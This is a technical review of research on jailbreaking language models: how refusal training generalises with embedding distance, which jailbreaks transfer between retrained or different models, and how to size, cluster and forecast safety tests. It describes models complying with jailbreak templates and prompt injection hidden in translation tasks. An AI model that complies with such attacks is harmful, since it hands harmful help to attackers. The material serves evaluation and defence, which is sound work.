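Wang and colleagues measured how training a model to refuse some jailbreak prompts changes its responses to others. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection. The prompts covered at least eight kinds of harm, and each appeared about 34 times in training. Before and after fine-tuning, they sampled ten responses from each model to each of 2,999 other jailbreak prompts. A judge model labelled each response as refusing, complying or ambiguous, and they dropped the ambiguous ones.

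For each test prompt x, they computed the distance to the nearest of the 47 training prompts q:

z(x) = min_q ‖φ(x) − φ(q)‖

The vectors φ come from the hidden states of the original model, so the fine-tuning doesn't affect the distances. In the main analysis, φ is the single direction that best fits the layer-averaged vectors of all the prompt's tokens. The distances are rescaled for each model so that the nearest test prompt is at 0 and the farthest at 1.

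In the best-fitting curve, refusal stays high near the training prompts, falls in a straight line farther away, then levels off.

| Model | Average refusal before | Average refusal after | Level near training prompts | Level far away | Distances over which refusal falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 81% | 100% | 22% | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 86% | 96% | 57% | 0.14 to 0.43 |
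| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 74% | 87% | 26% | 0.20 to 0.37 |

For Llama and Qwen, the refusal rate far from the training prompts is no higher than the average before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning probably did little for distant prompts. For Mistral, the rate far from the training prompts is 57%, compared with an average of 12% before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems to have increased refusals at every distance, though less for more distant prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that such training generalises only locally, which seems too strong for Mistral.

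The averages after fine-tuning overstate how broad the repair was, because Wang and colleagues chose 2,615 of the 2,999 test prompts for being close to the training prompts or to similar ones, and only 384 at random. A random sample of jailbreaks would probably have shown a smaller improvement.

The slope may also overstate the effect of distance. The curves show the refusal rate after fine-tuning rather than the increase it produced. If the original models already refused distant prompts less often, part of the slope existed before fine-tuning. Prompts near a training prompt also probably share its topic, jailbreak tactic or length, and the model could have learned to refuse based on any of these. Comparing near and far prompts that use the same tactic on the same topic would help separate these explanations.

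The results depended heavily on the choice of vector. Wang and colleagues considered seven kinds of vector and report three, all of which showed clear effects of distance. But for Mistral, when they averaged the last layer's hidden states over tokens, adding distance improved the fit score by only 6.7 over a flat line, compared with 3,667 for the main vector. They also modeled all prompts at the same distance as having the same refusal probability. Prompts vary much more than that, so the reported near-certainty that distance has an effect is exaggerated, although the differences in the table are too large to dismiss.

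A model that refused everything would also refuse more jailbreaks, so Wang and colleagues checked for side effects. Accuracy on 200 general-knowledge questions changed by at most 2 percentage points, and the models' ability to predict ordinary text changed by less than 5%. The models refused at most one of 30 harmless requests, but with so few requests, the true over-refusal rate could be as high as 15% at 95% confidence. The harmless requests were also plain, so a model that had learned to refuse anything written in the style of a jailbreak could pass this check and still refuse harmless role-play.

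The results held when fine-tuning could change slightly more of each model. However, every run used the same random seed and the same judge, and all three models are small.

### Protection as a ball around each repaired prompt

Wang and colleagues use a simple model of local repair, in which every training prompt s protects all prompts within a distance ε of it. The protected region is then a union of balls:

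V = B(s₁, ε) ∪ B(s₂, ε) ∪ …

They model this as a game between an evaluator and a trainer. In each round, the evaluator sends a prompt, which counts as a failure if it lies outside V. The trainer then adds the prompt and altered copies of it to the training data.

In their simplest example, the prompts lie on a circle of circumference 1. The evaluator has p = 5 prompts, evenly spaced, and sends them in order. The trainer can copy prompts and shift the copies by one or two thirds of the circle, so q = 3. Measured in fifteenths, the evaluator's prompts are at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the trainer's shifts are 5 and 10. A copy of the prompt at 0, shifted by 5, lands one fifteenth away from the evaluator's prompt at 6. No shifted copy ever lands closer than that to any of the evaluator's prompts. The smallest useful radius is therefore just above

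ε* = gcd(p, q) / (p · q) = 1/15

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. If ε is 1/15 or less, the shifted copies protect nothing, and the evaluator finds a failure in all five rounds. If ε is 0.08, which is just above 1/15, the trainer can stop the failures after three:

1. The evaluator sends the prompt at 0, and the trainer adds it.
2. The evaluator sends the prompt at 3. The trainer adds it and shifts copies of both prompts by 10. The copies land at 10 and 13, where they protect the prompts at 9 and 12.
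3. Only the prompt at 6 is still unprotected. The evaluator sends it, and the trainer adds it.

Raising ε slightly, from 0.066 to 0.08, thus reduces the number of failures from five to three. The trainer's choice of alterations can matter even more. If the trainer could shift by fifths instead of thirds, copies of the first prompt would land exactly on the other four, and adding all the copies at once would reduce the training to one round, however small ε was. With shifts of a sixth, the copies would be useless unless ε exceeded 1/30. Altered copies of a known jailbreak help only if they land near the prompts that attackers will send next.

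Protection fades gradually with distance, so the radius ε depends on the refusal rate that counts as protected. On Llama's fitted curve, refusal drops below 90% at a distance of about 0.10 and below 50% at about 0.32. Qwen's curve never reaches 90%, so at that threshold its training prompts protect no other prompts. Mistral's curve never falls below 57%, so at the 50% threshold a single ball covers every test prompt. The ball model also treats all prompts inside a ball as equally protected, although one wording may still fail while the rest do not.

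### Telling a general fix from a memorised one

If a developer trains a model on every benchmark prompt that produced a failure, finding no failures when the benchmark is rerun can be misleading. Those prompts are now at distance zero from the training data, so the result would be the same whether ε were almost zero or large enough to cover every jailbreak. For example, the fine-tuned Llama model refused practically every time on test prompts very close to the 47 it was trained on, but only 22% of the time on distant ones.

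To tell the two kinds of fix apart, a tester needs prompts that the developer has not trained on, at a range of distances from the prompts it has trained on. The tester needs new prompts after each fix, because a developer who runs the model can see every prompt the tester sends and train on it. If the prompts come from a published test, the developer may have trained on them even before the first test, as the Aithos Foundation suspects happened with the insider-trading scenario.

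Earlier results on repairing models from a few examples were more encouraging. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) proposed that developers adapt their defences quickly after seeing a handful of jailbreaks, instead of trying to block every attack in advance. Some of the defences generalised to other attacks from the same family. The fine-tuning experiments with past-tense requests and with batches of questions also worked against the form of prompt each one targeted.

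These successes are compatible with a repair that fades with distance, because prompts made by the same method may lie close together in the model's hidden states even when their subjects differ. Alternatively, the model may learn to recognise the method itself, wherever its prompts lie. Only in the second case would the repair stay strong on a prompt that uses a repaired method but is far from every training example, so an experiment that varied method and distance separately could decide between the two explanations. Until someone runs it, testers should check a repair on distant prompts that use the repaired method and on close prompts that use other methods.

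### The same training, run again

A developer may replace a model with one trained in the same way, without deliberately repairing any failures. If training data and methods determined which jailbreaks work, the new model would fail on the same prompts as the old one. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 150 models with about 1 billion parameters each.

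Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues used models from DataDecide, a public set of pretrained models. These covered 25 collections of pretraining data, with three runs per collection that differed only in random seed. They safety-trained two copies of each model on the same examples in different orders. They then sampled 20 responses from each copy to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how often it did not refuse.

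To compare two models, they correlated these non-refusal rates across prompts. With only 20 responses per prompt, even identical models' rates would not correlate perfectly, so they divided each correlation r by √(ρ_a ρ_b), where ρ_a and ρ_b measure how well each model's rates agree between two halves of its own responses. For one pair of models, this correction raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.81.

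| | Same pretraining run | Same data, new pretraining run | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Reliable failures that carry over | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Non-refusal on the other model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to that model | 99% | 93% | 92% |
| A lead of 10 to 20 points between two attack templates reverses | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

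Most of the change in the pattern of failures comes with the new pretraining run, and also changing the data adds little. The order was the same for all 25 data collections.

A reliable failure here is a prompt that the model failed to refuse in at least 90% of trials. Sampling noise makes the carry-over rates understate how often such prompts keep working. A prompt with a true non-refusal rate of 90% gets at least 18 non-refusals in 20 only 68% of the time, so two identical models would disagree about many borderline prompts. The third row doesn't use this threshold, and it shows that the prompts that worked best on one model worked nearly as well on another. Known failures are therefore worth testing first on any new model.

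Chang and colleagues looked at twelve models trained on one data collection and found that only 151 of the 3,212 prompts (4.7%) were reliable failures in all of them. The models come from just three pretraining runs, each post-trained four times, so including more runs would probably lower that number further.

Refusals shifted too. On average, a model refused 11.6% of the prompts in every response, but only 6.7% of the prompts had a non-refusal rate of 10% or less with all twelve models. At least two fifths of the prompts that one model always refused must therefore have exceeded that rate with another. Judge errors may explain some of these changes, but twenty refusals of a prompt by one model are weak evidence that its replacement will also refuse it.

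Some of the prompts combined one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 jailbreak templates, which let Chang and colleagues separate three influences: how strong the template is in general, how hard the request is for a model to refuse, and whether the template works unusually well or badly with that request. After they removed the first two, the average correlation between pretraining runs on the same data fell to about 0.42. The general strength of a template and the general difficulty of a request therefore carry over much better than the results for a particular combination. For testers who record individual prompts, this means that a template that worked on many requests is more likely to work on the next model than a prompt that worked only once.

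Even the ranking of templates was unstable. The most successful template stayed the same in 67% of pairs of models that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs pretrained on the same data in separate runs. Each template had 5 to 24 prompts, so sampling noise explains some of the changes, but it affects both groups.

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one model twice more with its original seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. The models still differed, because tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic grow during training. Models from these repeated runs correlated at 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds than to the 0.985 for a shared run. Old safety results may therefore not apply to a model retrained with the same code, data and seed.

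**The role of the refusal score.** The refusal direction accounts for about half of the difference between runs. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues changed one model's refusal score to match the score that another run gave the same prompt, after putting both on the same scale. They then measured how much of the gap this closed:

closure = (r_after − r_before) / (r_shared − r_before)

Closure is (r_after − r_before) / (r_shared − r_before), where r_before and r_after are the correlations between the two models before and after the change, and r_shared is the correlation between two models from the same run. If the correlation rises from 0.82 to 0.90 and r_shared is 0.984, closure is about 0.49. Closure averaged 0.492 over twelve tests. Assigning the scores to the wrong prompts made the two models less alike, so the result depends on each prompt's own score. A tester with access to both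 models could compare their refusal scores and retest the prompts whose scores changed most. However, the experiment covered only one data collection and one position in the models, and about half of the difference remained unexplained.

The study is limited by its models, which are far smaller than commercial ones, and by its judge, which missed many refusals. The average non-refusal rate was 53% by the judge's labels, but about 28% after correcting for its errors. Two of the researchers also labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand, and models from a shared run still agreed more with each other than with the rest. The gap in correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.20 using the judge's labels. A second judge and a different set of safety data produced similar gaps.

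The study doesn't test the change that users of commercial models probably meet most often, in which a developer keeps the pretrained model and gives it new safety training. The correlation of 0.984 comes from changing only the order of the training examples, so it isn't a reason to expect similar failures when a developer changes the examples themselves. Wang and colleagues raised Mistral's average refusal rate from 12% to 86% with 47 prompts.

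The pattern of failures is also distinctive enough to reveal some changes of model. Using 50 randomly chosen prompts, Chang and colleagues could identify which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from 98% of the time. A tester could rerun such a set of prompts to check whether a provider has replaced a model without changing its name. The check would probably miss a small update, because models from the same run have almost identical failure patterns, and nobody has shown that it works after substantial new training.

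### Transfer between different models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, asked whether a general measure of similarity between two models predicts which failures they share. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and helpful it was.

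The researchers defined a jailbreak's strength as its average score on the first model, and counted the jailbreak as a success on the second if at least one of the ten responses scored 0.5 or more. They measured transfer by AUC, which here is the chance that a jailbreak that succeeded on the second model had a higher strength than one that failed. They averaged the AUCs for transfer in both directions between the two models.

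Two models can have hidden states of different lengths, so their vectors can't be compared directly. Angell, Brinkmann and He instead took 10,000 harmless prompts, found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in each model, and compared the neighbours. The similarity of the two models is the number of neighbour pairs found in both, divided by the number found in either. If 50 of every prompt's 100 neighbours were the same in both models, the similarity would be 50/150, or one third.

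No pair of very similar models had weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so low similarity doesn't justify ignoring another model's failures. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 are that large. They form 15 pairs, four of which come from a single family, so the tighter relationship may partly reflect shared training. The researchers read the hidden states at 80% of each model's depth because that depth predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would on new models.

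An experiment by Angell, Brinkmann and He supports a causal link between model similarity and jailbreak transfer. They trained one model to imitate another's responses to harmless requests, mixing in some of the imitator's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful ones. They report that the two models became more similar and that jailbreaks found on the imitator worked better on the original. The imitator never saw the original's responses to harmful requests, so it can't simply have copied the shared failures. Imitation might still have made jailbreaks transfer by changing something other than neighbourhoods.

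These findings fit those of Chang and colleagues quite well. Models from one pretraining run are presumably very similar and share nearly all their failures, while models trained on different data still share many of the strongest ones. Computing the neighbourhood measure for the 150 small models would show whether separate runs on the same data have nearly identical neighbourhoods. If they do, the measure would miss whatever makes them fail on different jailbreaks.

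### Predicting a new model's overall failure rate

An outside tester who can't read hidden states can compare models by what they write. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, sent the same prompts to 79 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and converted the responses into text embeddings. With m prompts, the distance between models i and j is

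D_ij = ‖μ_i − μ_j‖ / √m

where μ_i lists model i's average response embeddings for all the prompts. To predict how often a new model fails, they used the measured failure rates of models close to it. The responses to harmless prompts were about as useful as those to a typical category of harmful ones, so even ordinary conversation carries some information about how readily a model refuses.

Combining this prediction with the new model's own failure rate on the same prompts worked best. With 50 prompts instead of the full 2,622, the combination identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with an average precision of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. The model's own failure rate had 73% of the weight with 50 prompts but 11% with one, so the comparison with other models helps most when a tester can send only a few prompts.

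The method predicts a model's overall failure rate, not which prompts it will fail on. Two models that each fail on 30% of prompts may fail on exactly the same ones, or may both fail on only 9% of prompts if their failures are independent. Chang and colleagues found that the pretraining data had little effect on which jailbreaks worked but accounted for about half of the variation in how often they worked, though with a wide margin of error.

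Helm and colleagues also tested whether defences carry over between models. Their defence adds one example of an attack and a refusal before the user's prompt. They chose the best example for each of 23 models and tried it on others. An example reduced failures more on models whose responses were similar to those of the model it was chosen for. Using the example from the model with the most similar responses worked about 2% better than using one from a model by the same provider, but this advantage is small and was measured with a judge that looks for refusal phrases. A defence chosen this way may be a sensible starting point for a new model, but the tester still has to find out which prompts get past it.

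## What a finite set of tests can support

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests, samples one response to each and finds no failures. If the results are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound p on the average failure rate satisfies (1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p is about 3.0%. If the 100 prompts are instead 20 requests in five wordings each, and all five wordings of a request always get the same result, the tester has only 20 independent observations. The bound then rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 13.9%.

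The better a tested prompt's result predicts the result of a prompt with a similar embedding, the less a tester learns by testing the second prompt too. A test set with many similar prompts can therefore provide less evidence than its size suggests.

### Counting independent prompts

Most groups of similar prompts fall between these two extremes. Statisticians describe them by the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which is 0 when results within a group agree no more than results from different groups, and 1 when results within a group are identical. For n prompts in groups of size g, the effective sample size is

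n_eff = n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

For 100 prompts in 20 groups of five, the effective sample size is 71 if the correlation within groups, ρ, is 0.1, 33 if it is 0.5, and 20 if it is 1. For the same ρ above zero, larger groups reduce the effective share of the sample further. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per group, a ρ of only 0.1 reduces the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one.

Prompts that look alike don't necessarily have correlated results. If every prompt failed with the same probability, single responses to 100 near-copies would be as informative as single responses to 100 unrelated prompts. Near-copies are less informative when failure rates differ between groups of similar prompts, and failures on harmful requests do cluster around certain requests.

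Kaur warns against putting n_eff into the exact formula for a bound, because n_eff is only an approximation based on variance. For 20 groups of five with no failures and a ρ of 0.5, using an effective sample of 33 gives a bound of 8.6%. A beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate drawn from a Beta distribution, gives 6.4%.

The correction can be very large. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and ρ averages 0.90. This reduces the effective sample size to about 130 and raises the 95% margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that allowing for groups more than tripled some standard errors on popular benchmarks. With few questions, even the usual correction for groups can fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared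 methods on simulated groups of questions, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

Repeated responses to one prompt also form a group. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response that the judge rated more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a failure rate of 0.2% to 1.2% per response.

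### Grouping prompts by their embeddings

Testers often don't know which prompts belong together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer the groups from text embeddings and the test results. For n prompts with m responses each, their model is

D ~ Binomial(50n, 0.01), S = min(n, D + 1)

p_k ~ Beta(1, 1) for each cluster k = 1, …, S

x_i ~ Binomial(m, p_k) for each prompt i in cluster k

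p̄ = (1/S) · Σ_k p_k

Here S is the number of clusters, x_i is the number of responses in which the attack on prompt i succeeds, and p_k is the success rate that all prompts in cluster k share. The overall rate p̄ weights every cluster equally.

For each possible S, an algorithm starts with every prompt in its own cluster and merges the closest clusters, by cosine similarity, until S remain. The model then weights each S by how well one rate per cluster explains the results:

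weight(S) ∝ Π_k B(1 + a_k, 1 + b_k)

where a_k and b_k count the successful and unsuccessful attacks in cluster k, and B is the Beta function. Clusters that mix prompts with very different results lower the weight.

Llewellyn and colleagues tried the model on four sets of 36 to 64 prompts from Garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses. The sets test whether a model

- outputs raw control codes for a computer terminal,
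- drifts into other text when told to repeat a word forever,
- obeys an instruction hidden in a translation task, or
- writes code that relies on JavaScript packages that don't exist.

One study sampled 25 responses per prompt from two older models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. Clustering cut the mean absolute error on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. Methods that treat every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the same range applied to 100 clean prompts, they would count as 18 to 77 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be between 3.8% and 15%.

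These factors partly reflect the model's starting assumptions. Its prior for the number of clusters is centered on about half the number of prompts, which already implies roughly a twofold overcount. For 58 prompts, 95% of the prior probability lies between about 20 and 41 clusters. Llewellyn and colleagues report that their estimates changed little under other broad priors.

Llewellyn and colleagues split each hand-labelled group of prompts between the training and test sets, so the reduction in error shows better prediction within familiar groups, not on new kinds of prompt.

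The intervals have the same limitation. For Mamba's control-code results, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 22% to 40%, while the clustered model's runs from 24% to 28%. Surprisingly, correcting for having fewer independent prompts makes the interval narrower. This happens because p̄ averages over the clusters in the test, and their rates are well measured with 25 responses per prompt. The interval leaves out uncertainty about clusters the test missed, which matters most for untested prompts.

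Giving clusters equal weight also changes what is measured, from an average over prompts to an average over kinds of prompt. With equal weights, the gap between Mamba and Pythia on the control-code prompts shrank from 10 percentage points to 2. A tester who wants the failure rate in use should weight each kind of prompt by how often users send it.

The model assumes that all prompts in a cluster share one success rate, but its results give some reason to doubt this. On the translation prompts, even clusters labelled by people reduced the error for Mamba by only 16%, so success rates probably still varied a good deal within those clusters.

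Rewordings of harmful requests are a harder test. Angell and colleagues tried 25 rewordings of each question and found that rewording could shift the failure probability by several orders of magnitude.

Suppose a cluster holds two prompts, each tested with 25 responses. One never fails and the other fails seven times (28%). If the model assumes both prompts have the same failure rate, it estimates that rate at 15%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 26%, which excludes both observed rates.

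The model can split the cluster in response to these results, which favour separate rates by about 16 to 1. But the embeddings determine the order in which clusters can be split. If these two prompts are the closest pair in the whole set, the algorithm merges them first, so the model can separate them only by putting every prompt in its own cluster.

Llewellyn and colleagues suggest letting rates vary within a cluster. A tester could then estimate how much they vary and use the cluster's average for planning without assuming it holds for every wording.

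### Covering the space of prompts

Testing prompts that are too close together reduces the effective sample size. Coverage is the share of relevant prompts that lie close enough to a tested one. Under local smoothness, each test gives evidence about a ball around its prompt, much like the protected balls in the model of local repair. Ideally, these balls would cover every prompt users might send.

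In one dimension, ten cells of width 0.1 cover the interval from 0 to 1. Cells of the same width number 100 in two dimensions and 10^d in d dimensions. Putting one test in each cell for a text embedding with 768 coordinates would therefore take 10^768 tests, far more than anyone could run. Even then, a prompt could be as far as 0.1 · √768 ≈ 2.8 from the test in its cell, which is the distance between opposite corners.

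Real texts fill only a small part of this space, as the research on routing found. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) estimates the intrinsic dimension of text embeddings, which is the number of independent directions in which nearby points vary. The method compares the distances from each text to its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability about 2^−d, so the ratios of these distances can be used to estimate d. For 10,000 Wikipedia passages, the estimates ranged from 11 to 81 depending on the encoder and its instructions, although some of the embeddings had 4,096 coordinates.

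The space around a single text can have even fewer dimensions. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) had language models write variations of medical abstracts. With Llama 3.2 1B, the variations of one text had an intrinsic dimension of 4 to 32 out of 768, and with GPT-2 the dimension grew with temperature. The intrinsic dimension of hidden states depends on the layer, and *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) found that it peaks in the intermediate layers.

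The table shows what these dimensions imply for a cube with sides of length 1. The last column gives the grid spacing possible with a million tests.

| Intrinsic dimension | Cells at spacing 0.1 | Spacing with a million tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 10^11 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 10^32 | 0.65 |
| 81 | 10^81 | 0.84 |

At the low end of the dimension estimates, a tester could cover the rewordings of one request. At 11 dimensions, a million tests would still leave gaps almost three times too wide, and a tester could not cover all prompts on all subjects. None of these estimates comes from harmful requests, and even where the dimension is low, failure probability may not vary smoothly from one prompt to similar ones.

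The cube is a pessimistic model in one respect, because users don't spread their prompts evenly. If most traffic falls in a few dense regions, a modest random sample can cover most of it. A tester can measure this coverage by drawing fresh prompts from real use and counting how many lie within the chosen distance of a tested prompt.

Existing safety benchmarks would probably do badly on that measure. Kaur compared two of them with 9,089 real user queries and found an average similarity of about 0.19 between benchmark prompts and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and user queries. This comparison is weak evidence of how well the benchmarks cover real attacks, because averages do not give the distance to the nearest test and most of the queries were ordinary requests.

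### Choosing the next test

A tester with a limited budget can choose the next prompt near known failures, far from every earlier test, or where the result is most uncertain.

Searching near known failures finds more of them for the same effort, as ranking prompts by their neighbours' results did on AIRBench, but it adds almost nothing to coverage. Picking the prompt farthest from all previous tests improves coverage, but it ignores the results so far and can waste tests on odd prompts that nobody would send. *Active Attacks* (2025) combines the two aims by repeatedly training the target model to resist the attacks already found, which pushes the attacking program into new regions. The later failures are therefore found in a retrained model rather than the original.

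Testing where uncertainty is greatest suits a tester who wants an accurate average. In active testing, a cheaper model, called a surrogate, first predicts how the target will do on each prompt in a pool. The tester samples prompts with high expected error more often, then corrects for having done so. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, choose M prompts from a pool of N and estimate the average error as

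R̂ = (1/M) · Σ_m v_m · ℓ_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · ( 1/((N − m + 1) · q_m) − 1 )

Here ℓ_m is the error on the m-th chosen prompt and q_m is the probability that the tester chose it. Under uniform sampling, every weight v_m is 1. When M is much smaller than N, a prompt that was twice as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling gets a weight of about one half.

The method typically cut the estimation error by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling on sentiment labelling, hate-speech detection and similar tasks. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for a target ten times larger. The method did badly on one dataset with many wrong labels. Safety judges also make errors, and a false alarm on a prompt that the surrogate predicted to be safe would get a large weight in the average.

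The method did not carry over directly to written answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that an adapted version was no better than random sampling, partly because the weights magnified the surrogate's mistakes. They instead sample ten answers per question from the surrogate, measure how much the answers disagree in meaning, and sort the questions into five groups by disagreement. Group h, with N_h questions, then gets a number of tests proportional to

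N_h · ( √(p_h(1 − p_h)) + 0.75 )

where p_h is the average share of the surrogate's answers that agree with its most common one. Random sampling within each group avoids the unstable weights. The squared error fell by up to 28% on exam-style benchmarks with models as recent as GPT-5.4.

The square root is at most 0.5, so the formula never samples one group more than about 1.7 times as heavily as another. This cautious allocation protects against a bad surrogate, but finding failures that occur in one prompt in 10,000 requires much heavier oversampling. Both methods estimate the average over a fixed pool, so neither can reveal failures on kinds of prompts that the pool lacks. Neither team tested refusals.

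The 3% bound also does not apply when an expert sends 100 prompts and chooses each one based on earlier results, because Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. One trial can still be strong evidence. If such campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. A tester can claim this only after measuring those success rates on other models, and developers rarely report them.

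### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A developer may test 1,000 prompts and then serve a billion. The simplest forecast, which Broadwater uses, multiplies the expected number of queries by the measured failure rate. If the tests found no failures, the forecast is zero however many queries are expected.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the failure probabilities of individual prompts instead, which can be informative even when every sampled response was safe. They convert each probability p into a score

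ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the share S(ψ) of prompts scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a log scale:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, then estimate that one prompt in n will score above −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose the line puts the failure probability at 0.1% for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 1% for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Along the line, −log p shrinks by the same ratio with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the riskiest prompt in 10,000 should fail 4.6% of the time and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

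Jones and colleagues tested this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of up to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and they were too low in 34% of cases. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling enough full responses would have taken too much compute. In a smaller test with sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the highest failure probability would exceed 50%.

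Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful answer instead of using the fixed sentence. Their forecasts from 30% of their 7,725 reworded questions closely matched the results for the other 70%. This was an easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every question had wordings in both sets, and because the set they forecast was only a little over twice the size of the set they forecast from.

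These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. They don't assume local smoothness or use embedding distance. The fitted line describes how risk is spread among prompts like those in the test, and it gives no information about kinds of prompts the test lacked. Jones and colleagues state the same-distribution assumption explicitly and note that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model.

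A forecast can fail even on prompts from the same distribution if a dangerous kind of prompt is rare. If one prompt in 10,000 uses some unusual format, a test of 1,000 prompts will contain none about 90% of the time, while a million prompts from users will contain about 100. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took real chatbot conversations that had been marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, and about 60 times too low in one example chosen to illustrate a large error. Jones and colleagues generated their requests automatically from fixed instructions, so those requests were probably less varied than real conversations.

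A developer with access to past conversations can make the test distribution more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays past conversations up to a user's message and has the new model write the next response. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, mostly because the simulation did not reproduce the live system accurately. Without the simulation problems, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changes in what users asked had a smaller effect.

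Replaying conversations cannot reveal much about very rare failures. Even after 100,000 independent conversations without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 30 per million. The data also come from users of an earlier model, so they will miss any attack that people invent after the new model is released.
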